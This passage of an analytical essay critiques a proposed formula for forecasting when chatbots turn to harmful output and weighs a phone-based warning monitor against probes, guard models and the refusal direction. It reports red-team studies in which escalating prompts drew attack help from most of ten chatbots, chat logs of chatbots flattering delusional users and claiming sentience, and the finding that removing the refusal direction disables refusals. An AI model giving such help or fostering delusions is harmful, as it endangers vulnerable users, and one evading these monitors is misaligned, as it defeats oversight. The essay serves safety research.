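Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts in full, and the same share when the 200 most relevant sentences were masked. Geng and colleagues conclude that the broader framing of the text drives the change more than specific information does. But the ten most relevant sentences alone changed 77% of Grok's answers, so a few relevant sentences can produce most of the effect even though the model doesn't need them. This redundancy can arise when the effects of many sentences add up. At 20 words a sentence, a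 text of 80,000 words has about 4,000 sentences, so masking 200 leaves 95% of them, each perhaps with a slight lean.

The formula explains DeepSeek-V3.1's results less easily. Masking 200 sentences reduced its answer changes from 17% to 7% for conservative texts but raised them from 10% to 28% for progressive ones. The formula could explain the increase only if the masked sentences had been keeping the answers from changing. The increase may also be noise, since there were only ten questions and three texts on each side.

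The formula does not predict the gap between what a model says and what it does. Facts from a persuader changed 73% of GPT-5's stated answers but 43% of its actions, while Claude's actions changed more often than its stated answers. In persuasion sessions of two to ten rounds, stated answers changed early, but actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. Johnson and Huo could define separate pairs of basins for statements and tool choices, which could then tip at different times. But the theory gives no reason to expect actions to lag, and a forecast based on a model's statements could indicate no problem while its actions were still changing.

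Geng and colleagues recorded the models' outputs but not their internal vectors, and they did not identify the mechanism. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1 are open models, so other researchers can rerun those conversations and calculate C·(D − B) before and after each one. If the formula describes these models, the sign should change for the answers that flipped and stay the same for the others.

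## What data from commercial chatbots shows

The formula needs vectors from inside the model, which the makers of commercial chatbots keep private. A forecaster can't work them out from the text of a reply, because many different sets of vectors would lead to the same words. The forecaster would also need the model's full input, which usually includes hidden instructions from the chatbot's maker and sometimes notes on the user's earlier conversations.

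Johnson and Huo acknowledged in February that they had no access to ChatGPT-4o's vectors. Their evidence on commercial chatbots is therefore indirect. They compare the formula with patterns in other people's studies, and in one test they use an open model's vectors in place of ChatGPT's.

### Two studies of dangerous requests

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online harm, carried out two of these studies. For *Fake Friend*, published in August 2025, its researchers sent 60 high-risk prompts to ChatGPT-4o, 20 times each. Johnson and Huo report that 53% of the 1,200 responses contained harmful content. The rate was 44% for self-harm, 50% for substance abuse and 66% for eating disorders.

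In the second study, *Killer Apps* (March 2026), researchers tested ten chatbots from ten companies in conversations that escalated in four stages towards a violent attack, and analysed 720 responses. Johnson and Huo report that eight of the ten chatbots assisted the supposed attacker in more than half of their responses. The harmful rate was 100% for Perplexity, 97% for Meta AI and 31% for Claude, the lowest of the ten. Claude also refused and discouraged the user in 76% of its responses. Those two figures add up to 107%, so at least 7% of Claude's responses must have both discouraged the user and given some help.

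CCDH chose its prompts to provoke harmful answers, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary users get such answers. They show that chatbots with safety training can give dangerous help to someone who persistently asks for it. Johnson and Huo's summaries don't include the number of acceptable outputs before the first harmful one, which n\* predicts.

### Four patterns and a stand-in model

In both preprints, Johnson and Huo match four patterns in *Fake Friend* to parts of the formula. They argue in February that these patterns are not generic properties of language models. Each has a fairly ordinary alternative explanation, though:

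| Pattern in ChatGPT-4o's responses | Johnson and Huo's explanation | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rates differ between subjects | The gap between A·D and A·B differs between subjects | OpenAI trained the model to refuse more firmly on some subjects |
| A change to the prompt can suddenly get past a refusal | Content that leans towards D brings n\* down to about 0 | Any choice between refusing and helping has a threshold |
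| Harm becomes more severe as the conversation goes on | Each D makes further Ds more likely | The tester asks for more, and the model follows |
| The same prompt gives mixed results | Chance decides the outcome near the boundary | The chatbot draws its words partly at random |

The formula's match to the data is especially loose for severity. It puts all undesirable output in a single category, D, so it doesn't distinguish a mildly harmful answer from a very harmful one. Johnson and Huo also report that ChatGPT-4o's responses sometimes alternate between B and D, which they attribute to the logistic map. Because the theory can accommodate both steady escalation and alternation, observing either one gives it little support.

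The 20 repeats of each prompt could provide a sharper test of the formula. An overall rate of 53% could mean that about half the prompts nearly always produced harm and the rest almost never did, or that every prompt produced harm about half the time. The formula predicts a mix of harmful and harmless answers to the same prompt only near the boundary. Researchers who could measure each prompt's gap could check whether the prompts with the largest gaps gave the most consistent answers.

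Johnson and Huo's May preprint comes closest to testing the formula on a commercial chatbot, using Pythia-12B as a stand-in for ChatGPT-4o. They took eight case-study prompts from *Fake Friend*, wrote sample phrases for each subject without using CCDH's labels, and calculated A·(D − B) from Pythia's penultimate layer. The sign matched the expected outcome in all eight cases. If each sign were a coin flip, the chance of eight matches would be 1 in 256.

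A coin flip is too weak a baseline for judging the eight correct predictions. The cases come from a report about harmful answers, so someone who always predicted harm would presumably also score eight out of eight. The gap also tends to be positive for loaded questions in general. It was positive in 15 of the 18 cases in the February tests, and at that rate eight positive signs in a row would occur about 23% of the time. Prompts on the same subject also share their B and D vectors, so the eight results are less independent than they look. The test would have been much more informative if it had included eight similar prompts that ChatGPT had answered well.

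Substituting Pythia-12B for ChatGPT-4o is also a problem, because Johnson and Huo's procedure requires new centroids for every model and Pythia-12B, unlike ChatGPT-4o, has no training to refuse. Its vectors can show that a prompt's wording resembles the harmful phrases, but they give the same forecast for a prompt whichever chatbot receives it. In *Killer Apps*, the harmful rates of the ten chatbots ranged from 31% to 100% under the same four-stage procedure.

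Johnson and Huo interpret the four stages of that procedure as additions to the conversation that each push it further towards D. But each stage also brings the user closer to planning an attack, so a later request may be harder to answer safely even without the earlier ones. Comparing a chatbot's responses to the final request on its own and after the first three stages would separate the two effects.

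### The Stanford chat logs

The most substantial evidence comes from real conversations. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The researchers found participants through a survey between September 2025 and January 2026, and through the Human Line Project, which supports people with such experiences. They excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions.

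The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half the conversations have 14 messages or fewer, but the longest has 5,067. One participant supplied 31% of all messages, and two supplied 48%. Where the model was known, 81% of messages came from chats with GPT-4o and about 12% from GPT-5. According to Harrison Dupré, in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4o, which was notorious for flattering its users.

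Moore and colleagues defined 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. There were 391,562 messages, too many to label by hand, so the researchers used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model. It read each message together with the three before it and scored each code from 0 to 10. A message received a code if its score for that code reached 7, or 9 for the codes about harm and a few others.

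The researchers then labelled 560 messages themselves. Gemini agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time, and its errors were mostly false alarms. Of 250 messages that Gemini had flagged, the human majority rejected the flag on 86, or about a third. The raters also often disagreed with one another, which is understandable for judgments such as whether a chatbot has overstated someone's importance. For the two most sensitive codes, users' suicidal and violent thoughts, two researchers checked every flagged message by hand.

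By these labels, the chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21% of their messages. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, they discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases. They discouraged violence in only 17% of cases where a user expressed violent thoughts. Moore and colleagues stress that their sample is not representative and that their findings are correlations. The logs omit the hidden system and context messages in ChatGPT's files, which can influence a reply.

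### The regression on 207,443 replies

Johnson and Huo used the Stanford labels to test what the formula implies for long conversations. They sorted messages into D and other content, and kept the chatbot replies that had at least one earlier turn. This left 207,443 replies in 3,278 conversations, from all 19 participants. They used logistic regression to estimate how three features of the conversation change the odds that the next reply is D.

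Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 2 doubles this to 0.5, which is a 33% chance. The last column below applies each of Johnson and Huo's odds ratios to a reply that would otherwise have a 20% chance of being undesirable:

| Feature of the conversation so far | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | A 20% chance becomes |
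|---|---|---|---|
| Share of earlier content that is D | 4.73 | 3.48 to 6.42 | 54% |
| The user's last turn is D | 2.70 | 1.75 to 4.18 | 40% |
| Length | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.17 | 21% |

The p-value for the share of earlier D content is about 3 × 10^−23. This calculation assumes the uncertainty is well known, but 19 participants are too few to estimate it precisely. A more cautious calculation that allows for the small number of participants gives a p-value of roughly 1 in 100 million, which is still very strong evidence of an association in these logs.

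Johnson and Huo also tested whether undesirable replies come in runs. They calculated the correlation between each reply's label and the next one's, then shuffled the labels within each conversation 100 times. The real correlation was 0.09, while the shuffled ones averaged −0.07 with very little variation, so the clustering is not due to chance, but it is weak. In the simple attention head, every D leads to another D, whereas these chatbots repeatedly moved in and out of undesirable content.

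Johnson and Huo's argument relies on the order of the three odds ratios, which depends on the units. An odds ratio describes the effect of a one-unit increase, and the main text of the May preprint doesn't define the units for share and length. If the share runs from 0 to 1, the ratio of 4.73 compares a conversation with no earlier D content to one whose earlier content is all D. An increase of ten percentage points would then raise the odds by only 17%, and a single undesirable user turn would have the same effect as an increase of 64 points. The user's latest message would usually matter more than the history on that scale, but the history could easily matter more if the unit is a typical difference between conversations.

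### Rival explanations

Johnson and Huo argue that their theory predicts this order and that no competing account does. They reason that if chatbots simply deteriorated in long conversations, length would have an odds ratio above 1. If chatbots mainly reacted to the latest message, the user's last turn would have a much larger ratio than the history. If topics merely persisted, the last turn and the history would have about the same ratio.

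The claim about topics is wrong in general. Suppose half of someone's conversations are about prophecy and half are about work. The chatbot gives undesirable replies 40% of the time when the topic is prophecy and 12% when it is work, and no reply affects the next. The odds are 0.67 and 0.14, almost a fivefold difference. The share of earlier undesirable replies would predict the next one well because it indicates the topic, and length would predict nothing. If the chatbot also tended to go along with the user's latest message, that message would have an effect of its own. Together, these two assumptions reproduce the whole pattern without any competition for attention.

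Johnson and Huo accounted for the similarity between messages from the same participant, but that doesn't remove the differences between one person's conversations. Their shuffling test handles these differences better because it rearranges labels only within a conversation, so a topic that stays the same throughout can't explain the runs. The runs could still come from a topic that changes halfway, or from a user who spends an hour on a screenplay and then starts talking to one of its characters.

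Users also steer these conversations. Moore and colleagues found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. Someone who wants a romance with a chatbot will keep returning to the subject, so the chatbot's romantic replies will cluster whether or not each one makes the next more likely.

Flattery is another possible explanation. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues model a perfectly rational user whose beliefs can still spiral when talking to a sycophantic chatbot. Forcing the chatbot to be factual reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, presumably because the chatbot can still be selective about which facts it offers. In such a spiral, the earlier conversation would predict later replies because it shapes what the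 user believes, and therefore what the chatbot endorses. The cause would be the chatbot's tendency to please, which its makers can change through training.

Some of the association may come from the labelling. Gemini labelled each message after seeing the three before it. Its instructions were to use them only to clarify the meaning, but a run of delusional messages could still make it more likely to flag an ambiguous reply. Because the same labels supply both the predictors and the outcome, such errors would make the association look stronger. Johnson and Huo acknowledge that the regression tests how undesirable content spreads through a conversation but does not directly test the vectors that are supposed to cause it.

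The result for length is the easiest to misread because length and undesirable content are related. Moore and colleagues found that romantic messages and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations, and that a romantic message predicted more than twice as much further conversation. If a long conversation gives undesirable content more chance to build up, and that content leads to more of the same, a regression that holds the share of such content constant will hide part of the effect of length.

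*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a later study with many of the same researchers, tested the effect of giving models more of a conversation to read. The researchers took excerpts of up to 20 messages from the Stanford logs and had newer models write the chatbot's replies, then added earlier messages from the same conversation. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time without the extra messages and 41.1% of the time with 350 of them.

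They also adjusted for how often the chatbot's earlier messages had shown the same behaviour. Every 100 extra messages still added about 4 percentage points to the rate of delusional replies and about 6 points to the rate of romantic or similarly personal ones. The rates of sycophancy and direct help with harm did not clearly change.

This undermines using the regression to dismiss length as a factor, at least for newer models. The formula could still be correct, because the extra messages came from delusional conversations and may have leaned towards D in ways the adjustment missed, for instance through what the user wrote. Adding hundreds of neutral messages instead would show whether length alone has an effect.

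### The claim of an advance prediction

Johnson and Huo describe the Stanford result as the confirmation of a "time-stamped" prediction. They posted their first tipping paper on 29 April 2025, and the Stanford study appeared on 17 March 2026, almost eleven months later. In their May preprint, they list three predictions that they date to the earlier paper:

- A larger share of earlier D content brings the turn closer and matters more than length.
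- An undesirable user turn is a strong immediate trigger.
- A chatbot that has started to produce D tends to continue.

Only the last of these is in the main text of the April 2025 paper, where Johnson and Huo state that the attention head keeps producing bad output forever once it has turned. They consider a single response to a single prompt, so there are no user turns to act as triggers. The formula doesn't give the missing prediction either, because it adds up the prompt's symbols without giving extra weight to the latest one.

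The prediction about history follows only partly from the formula. If one treats the earlier conversation as a prompt, the formula implies that D content brings the turn closer. With the vectors used earlier, each D in the prompt lowers n\* by 4.6. But each B also lowers it, by 1, because the formula for a delayed turn assumes that good output pulls the model towards D. A longer run of good replies should therefore bring the turn closer too, unless the user's questions push it back, so an odds ratio of about 1 for length does not obviously follow from the formula.

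In their April paper, Johnson and Huo blamed a chatbot's turn to harmful answers on attention that spreads more thinly as the text gets longer, which is a kind of length effect. A year later, they cited the lack of a length effect as evidence against explanations based on fatigue in long conversations. The April argument concerned one response and the later regression concerns whole conversations, so the two don't strictly contradict each other, but a reader of the April paper would more likely have predicted that length matters.

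Johnson and Huo also chose how to turn the Stanford codes into D labels, and which features to include in the regression, after the logs were described publicly. An advance prediction in the usual scientific sense requires fixing those choices beforehand. The date does show that they had a theory of persistent bad output before this evidence appeared, and the evidence broadly agrees with it.

### Differences between companies, and newer models

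Johnson regards existing safeguards as insufficient, according to Live Science. The CCDH results support him because every safeguard failed some of the time, but they also show how much safeguards matter. All ten chatbots faced the same kind of escalation, yet Perplexity's rate of harmful answers was more than three times Claude's. If all ten share the same competition for attention, that competition can't explain the gap, which must come from what the companies do differently, such as training, hidden instructions, filters and access to web search.

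Johnson and Huo accept that Claude's refusals show a company can intervene successfully. But their view that safety training leaves the underlying competition in place is compatible with any rate of harmful answers, because it attributes a low rate to training having moved B and D apart and a high rate to the competition having returned. Researchers could test this view by measuring an open model's vectors before and after safety training, using them to predict which conversations will turn out differently, and then running those conversations.

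*DelusionEval* provides newer results, although companies have since released later models than the ones it covers. For every user message in an excerpt, each model read the original conversation up to that point and wrote its own reply. The next test then went back to the original text, so a model never had to live with its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.1 judged the replies. The table gives the percentage that showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming sentience, and the percentage that helped with harm in the excerpts chosen for that subject:

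| Source of the replies | Delusional behaviour | Help with harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.2% | 0% |

The original figures are high partly because Moore and colleagues selected excerpts in which the chatbot had behaved badly. GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, did much better on a second run, but some improvement is inevitable after that kind of selection. The researchers add that the original chatbots may also have had hidden instructions or memories of other conversations, which the new run lacked. If so, the visible conversation alone would not have been enough to predict their replies.

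GPT-5.4's result is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the theory, which predicts that a conversation full of delusional replies will pull a model towards giving more of them. GPT-5.4 was shown such conversations and avoided delusional replies about five times out of six. It gave them more often when it was shown more of the conversation, so the history had some influence, but training evidently had much more.

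Newer models are not always better. Among OpenAI's models, the delusional rate rose from 32% for GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 16% for GPT-5.4. Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 4.7 gave romantic or similarly personal replies 27% of the time, twice as often as the smaller Haiku 4.5. Longer reasoning before each reply did not make much difference.

Testers' notes in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, are similarly mixed. They describe GPT-4o claiming consciousness and GPT-5 calming a user's more delusional impulses. But one tester found that GPT-5 kept entertaining ideas it could have shut down.

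Alibaba's small open model Qwen3.5-9B had one of the lowest delusional rates in *DelusionEval*, about 13%, but it was the worst at discouraging harm. It did so in 5% of the relevant replies, compared with 25% for the original chatbots and 63% for GPT-5.4. A single gap between B and D can't describe a model that does well on one measure and badly on the other. A forecast for Qwen would need separate sample phrases for each kind of behaviour. Because Qwen's vectors are public, researchers could test the forecast on the conversations that went wrong.

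## What a warning on the phone would require

The formula can't be used on ChatGPT because it requires access to the model's internal vectors. This is less of a problem on a phone, where a local model does all its calculations in the device's own memory. Johnson and Huo want to use those vectors to warn people during a conversation. According to Europa Press, they think a few simple calculations would be enough to build a "warning light" into future phones.

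### How the monitor would work

Johnson and Huo outlined the design in February, and their May preprint adds a fresh forecast at every turn of the conversation. Put together, the procedure has four steps:

1. Before release, someone runs sample phrases through the phone's model and stores the average vectors for B and D, one pair for each subject.
2. As the model reads and writes, the monitor copies each token's vector from the penultimate layer and updates a running total for the conversation.
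3. The monitor takes the dot products of that total with B and D. If D is ahead, n\* is 0. If B is ahead and stable, no turn is due. Otherwise the monitor calculates n\*.
4. If n\* falls below a chosen threshold, the warning comes on. The model itself carries on as before.

The vectors from the earlier examples, with C at (0.2, 0.2), show how the forecast would move during a conversation:

| Event | n\* before rounding | Forecast |
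|---|---|---|
| The user's prompt is AAAA | 3.99 | 4 |
| The model writes B | 2.99 | 3 |
| The user adds CC | 1.14 | 2 |
| The model writes B | 0.14 | 1 |
| The model writes B | −0.86 | 0, so D comes next |

With a threshold of 3, the light comes on after the user's two remarks, while two good outputs remain. Most of the other changes in n\* are a countdown, since each B lowers it by 1. The drop after the user's remarks is more useful because it shows what brought the turn closer.

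The monitor needs little arithmetic compared with the model. Johnson and Huo estimate that the monitor's work grows in proportion to d, the number of entries in a vector, while the model's work grows with d². A dot product multiplies d pairs of numbers, but each layer of the model multiplies vectors by tables with d rows or more. In the smallest GPT-2, where d is 768, two dot products take about 3,000 operations, and producing one token takes roughly 250 million.

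Storage is no obstacle either. A pair of centroids for GPT-2 takes up about 6 kilobytes, so one pair for each of a hundred subjects in each of 20 languages would need 12 megabytes. Checking all 2,000 pairs at every token would add about 2.5% to the model's computation.

A plain average over the conversation, though, would make the monitor slow to react. Suppose 980 tokens of harmless talk have an average score of −0.11 for C·(D − B), and the model then starts writing D, which scores +0.34. The average turns positive only after about 320 tokens of D, or some 240 words, and by then the user has read the harmful answer. A monitor could give more weight to recent text, but Johnson and Huo's accuracy figures come from short single questions and don't show which weighting would work.

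Immediate turns leave hardly any time for a warning. To protect users from them, the phone would have to hold back the start of the answer until the monitor had checked it.

### Vectors, phrases and someone to choose them

An app that comes with its own open model can monitor the penultimate layer if its developers adapt the software that runs the model. Outside developers can only send text to the models that Apple and Google build into their phones and get text back, so only Apple or Google could add the warning light to those models.

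The stored centroids are also specific to one version of a model. Phone makers compress models to save memory and replace them from time to time, and both change the vectors. Johnson and Huo point out that the phrases can be updated without changing the model. But after any change to the model, someone has to recompute the centroids by running the phrases through it again. This takes little time, but if somebody forgets, the monitor will keep comparing new vectors with old centroids and give no sign that anything is wrong.

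Johnson and Huo think choosing the phrases takes the most effort, and compare it to defining the labels for a classifier. They call it a one-time task for each subject and culture, but the phrases will probably need updating as guidelines in medicine and law change. Slang for drugs or self-harm changes even faster.

The monitor must also work out which subject a conversation is about. Johnson and Huo argue that one pair of basins will always be in closest competition, and that adding further undesirable basins to the formula is straightforward. The algebra may be straightforward, but monitoring more subjects raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of 100 subjects had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm in a given conversation, 63% of harmless conversations would set off at least one.

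Someone also has to decide what counts as undesirable, and on a private device that may be the user. A doctor who wants to avoid a dangerous mistake has good reason to leave the warning on. In one case that Johnson and Huo reproduce, researchers posing as a teenager led DeepSeek-V3 to give usable advice on long-range rifles in connection with a named political target. A real user with that aim would want the answer and ignore the warning. Someone thinking about suicide may ignore it too. In these cases the warning would have to trigger an action, such as stopping the answer or showing a crisis line, and the phone's owner would have to be unable or unwilling to switch it off.

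### Missed warnings and false alarms

Choosing a sensible threshold requires knowing how often the monitor misses a turn to harmful answers and how often it gives a false alarm. The closest available figures come from Johnson and Huo's sentence audit, which had no misses in 13 immediate turns and two false alarms in the five texts that began well.

A false-alarm rate of two in five would be far too high for a phone, but five texts are too few to establish a rate. The 95% interval runs from about 12% to 77% for false alarms, and from zero to about 23% for missed turns. The texts were also answers to loaded questions, and most conversations on a phone aren't about a flat Earth or hurting people.

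Suppose one conversation in 100 turns harmful, and the monitor catches every harmful one. If it also gave false alarms in 40% of the harmless conversations, only about one warning in 40 would be right, and people would soon ignore the warnings. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, about half the warnings would be right. The audit is much too small to show which rate is closer to the real one.

A delayed turn is a harder problem for the monitor, because it can happen only if B·D is larger than B·B, and then even text exactly at B has a larger dot product with D than with B. With the example vectors, B's own score is 0.72 − 0.64 = +0.08, which is on the undesirable side of the boundary, so a conversation of only ideal answers would set off the alarm. That alarm is correct if the theory is right, because the next output will be D, but if the theory is wrong for that model, the monitor will flag the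 model's best answers. Only counts of what models write after a long run of good output can show which is true, and the published scores contain very few such cases.

Johnson and Huo suggest treating cases near the boundary as uncertain, which a phone could show with an amber light. This would take little computation, because the monitor can calculate the confidence interval from the dot products with the 12 sample phrases. But most of the February cases were that close to the boundary, so the light would usually be amber. Johnson and Huo also found that a higher temperature setting widens the uncertain zone, and chatbots normally run at higher temperatures than those tested.

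The two preprints describe a design and its expected cost, and the press accounts present the light as a hope for future phones. None describes a finished product, a trial with users, or a measurement of how far in advance a warning comes.

### Pushing the turn past the end of the answer

Johnson and Huo call their system a "lite controller", and a controller would do more than warn. Their second proposal is to delay the turn to harmful content so that the answer ends first, either by adding content to the conversation or by changing the training.

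Adding content is the easier option, but the phone has to keep doing it as the model produces more outputs. In the February example, each piece of content at (−0.2, −0.2) raises n\* by 0.674, so a phone would have to add 27 pieces to get 20 good outputs from prompt A instead of one. Each good output then lowers n\* by 1, so in a long conversation the phone would need to add roughly three pieces for every two outputs. At 15 tokens each, the added pieces would contain more text than many answers, and the model would have to process all of it, which would cancel much of the benefit of a monitor that needs very little computation.

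The evidence that added content can delay a harmful turn is also weaker than the evidence that it can hasten one. Johnson and Huo cite their own calculation and the *Fake Friend* study as confirming that content can move the turn in both directions. In that study, testers got past ChatGPT's refusals by adding context, which fits the harmful direction, but the study doesn't show added content keeping a model safe for longer. The GPT-2 conversations do include changes from bad answers to good ones, but a model may improve after a helpful remark only because it imitates the remark. Adding equally long passages that lean towards B, towards D or towards neither would help separate an effect of alignment from an effect of having more text.

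Training could achieve more than adding 27 pieces of text, and with a smaller change. If training moved B in the example from (0.8, 0) to (0.91, 0), B·B would be 0.828 and B·D would be 0.819, so B would be stable and the delayed turn would disappear.

It would not protect against immediate turns, however. After the same change, the prompt ACC, with C at (0.2, 0.2), still makes the head produce D at once. A trainer also can't move one vector without affecting the others, because B is an average over sample phrases, and the weights that produce it also produce the vectors for every other subject. A developer could add a training penalty whenever B·D exceeds B·B, but training might avoid the penalty by changing the lengths of those vectors without changing what the model writes, so the developer would have to check the text as well as the dot products.

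### The safeguards already on phones

The case for the warning light depends on the claim that phones have few other safeguards. Johnson and Huo wrote in February that phones can run language models without real-time checks, content filtering or any way to patch them. They argue that defences that act while a model is running need a connection to the cloud.

Their own proposed monitor is a counterexample to that last point, since it acts while the model is running and needs no connection. If a phone can calculate dot products offline, it can also run other probes and small classifiers offline.

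In 2024 Meta released a compressed version of Llama Guard, a language model trained to label conversations as safe or unsafe. It takes up 440 megabytes, and Meta reported that it processed at least 30 tokens a second on an ordinary Android phone's processor. It labeled conversations about as well as an uncompressed version roughly seven times its size.

To support their claim about missing checks, Johnson and Huo cite Apple's 2024 preview of Apple Intelligence, a Google announcement about Gemini Nano from the same year, and Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2. These are odd choices, since much of the Llama 2 paper is about training the chat version to be safe, and Apple's on-device model also has checks. Apple said in 2025 that this model has about 3 billion parameters, and the software apps use to access it checks prompts and responses for sensitive content by default. These checks run on the device,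 though they may well be inadequate.

"No ability to patch" is also too strong for most phones. A phone that is offline during a consultation can download a new model that evening. The description fits better when a device stays disconnected for long periods, as a soldier's might, or when the user never replaces the downloaded model.

Johnson and Huo's worry is best founded for downloaded open models. A user can run a base model with no safety training, or a chat model whose refusals have been removed, in an app with no filter. No company is then responsible for adding a safeguard, and the user can also leave out the warning light.

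GPT-2, one of the test models, falls within the range of 100 million to 3 billion parameters that Johnson and Huo give for models on mobile devices, but developers usually put chat-trained models such as Llama, Gemma and Phi on phones. A useful trial would run the monitor on one of these chat-trained models, with its usual instructions and temperature, because safety training may have changed the vectors that the monitor reads.

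### Probes, the refusal direction and guard models

A phone maker that wanted a warning could choose from several existing methods. They differ in what they read and in what someone has to prepare:

| Method | What it reads | What someone must prepare | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| B–D monitor | Vectors from the penultimate layer | Sample phrases for B and D | An immediate turn, a delayed turn with a count, or no turn |
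| Linear probe | Vectors from a chosen layer | Labelled examples, and weights fitted to them | A score for the text so far |
| Refusal direction | Vectors from a chosen layer | Sets of harmful and harmless requests | How strongly the model leans towards refusing |
| Small guard model | The text itself | Many labelled conversations and a full training run | "Safe" or "unsafe", often with a category |

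Because a guard model reads text, it works with any chatbot, keeps working after an update to the chatbot's model, and can in principle distinguish "The Earth is not flat" from "The Earth is flat". It also needs much more computation. A guard with a billion parameters would add substantially to the computation of a 3-billion-parameter phone model, and it would be eight times the size of the smallest GPT-2.

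Probes need nearly as little computing as the proposed monitor. McKenzie and colleagues reported in 2025 that probes for spotting high-stakes conversations did about as well as medium-sized language models acting as monitors, with around a millionth of the computing. The same year, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a probe for deceptive answers in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. These figures don't carry over to a phone's warning light, which would have to detect harmful advice rather than deception. But the B–D monitor still lacks figures of this kind, which give the false-alarm rate along with the share of cases caught.

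In July, Huo and Johnson called their measure a "prescribed geometric projection" and not a trained classifier. This reduces the need for labelled data, but it also means nobody has adjusted the boundary at zero to fit the model's actual errors. A developer with a few hundred labelled conversations could keep the direction and move the boundary to where it made the fewest mistakes. That would turn the measure into an ordinary probe and might well improve it.

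The refusal direction needs no fitted weights either. Arditi and colleagues computed it by subtracting the average vector for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. In 13 open chat models, removing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. So a phone could use it to check whether a request has triggered the model's own safety training. The same result shows how easily the owner of an open model can remove that training.

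Johnson and Huo found a cosine of 0.04 between the refusal direction and their B–D axis for the capital of France, as expected, since the difference between Paris and London has nothing to do with harm. For the loaded questions, the cosine ranges from 0.38 to 0.65, so the refusal direction accounts for 14% to 42% of the axis's squared length.

Pythia-12B is an awkward model for this comparison because it is a base model, not trained to refuse. A direction built from harmful and harmless requests can still separate them in such a model, but there are no trained refusals for it to control. The overlap could be larger or smaller in the kind of chat model that phones run. Even two directions that are far from identical may raise the alarm in the same conversations, so a phone maker would want to compare which conversations trigger each one.

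Timing is the advantage that Johnson and Huo stress most. They argue that their formula gives n\*, the time of the turn, while the refusal direction and current safety training give no such warning. This is a fair description of how people normally use these tools. A guard model classifies the text it is given and doesn't estimate how many good sentences are left before the turn.

But a probe could produce a forecast with one more step. In the simplified head, the weighted total of the scores rises by the same amount with each B. For the prompt AAAA, the total starts at −0.606 and reaches −0.454 after one B. Someone who knew only these two readings could extend the line and predict a turn after three more Bs, as the formula does. The formula gets the slope from B·D − B·B before the model has written anything, while a probe has to wait for at least one output.

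That head start is useful only if the predicted slope is right, which a phone can check as the answer grows. If the formula predicts a rise of 0.15 per sentence but the total is flat or falling, the monitor should abandon its count and follow the measured values. A combined design would use the formula for a first estimate, then correct it based on what the model does. It would need little more computing than the original, and its records would show how often the predicted slope was wrong.
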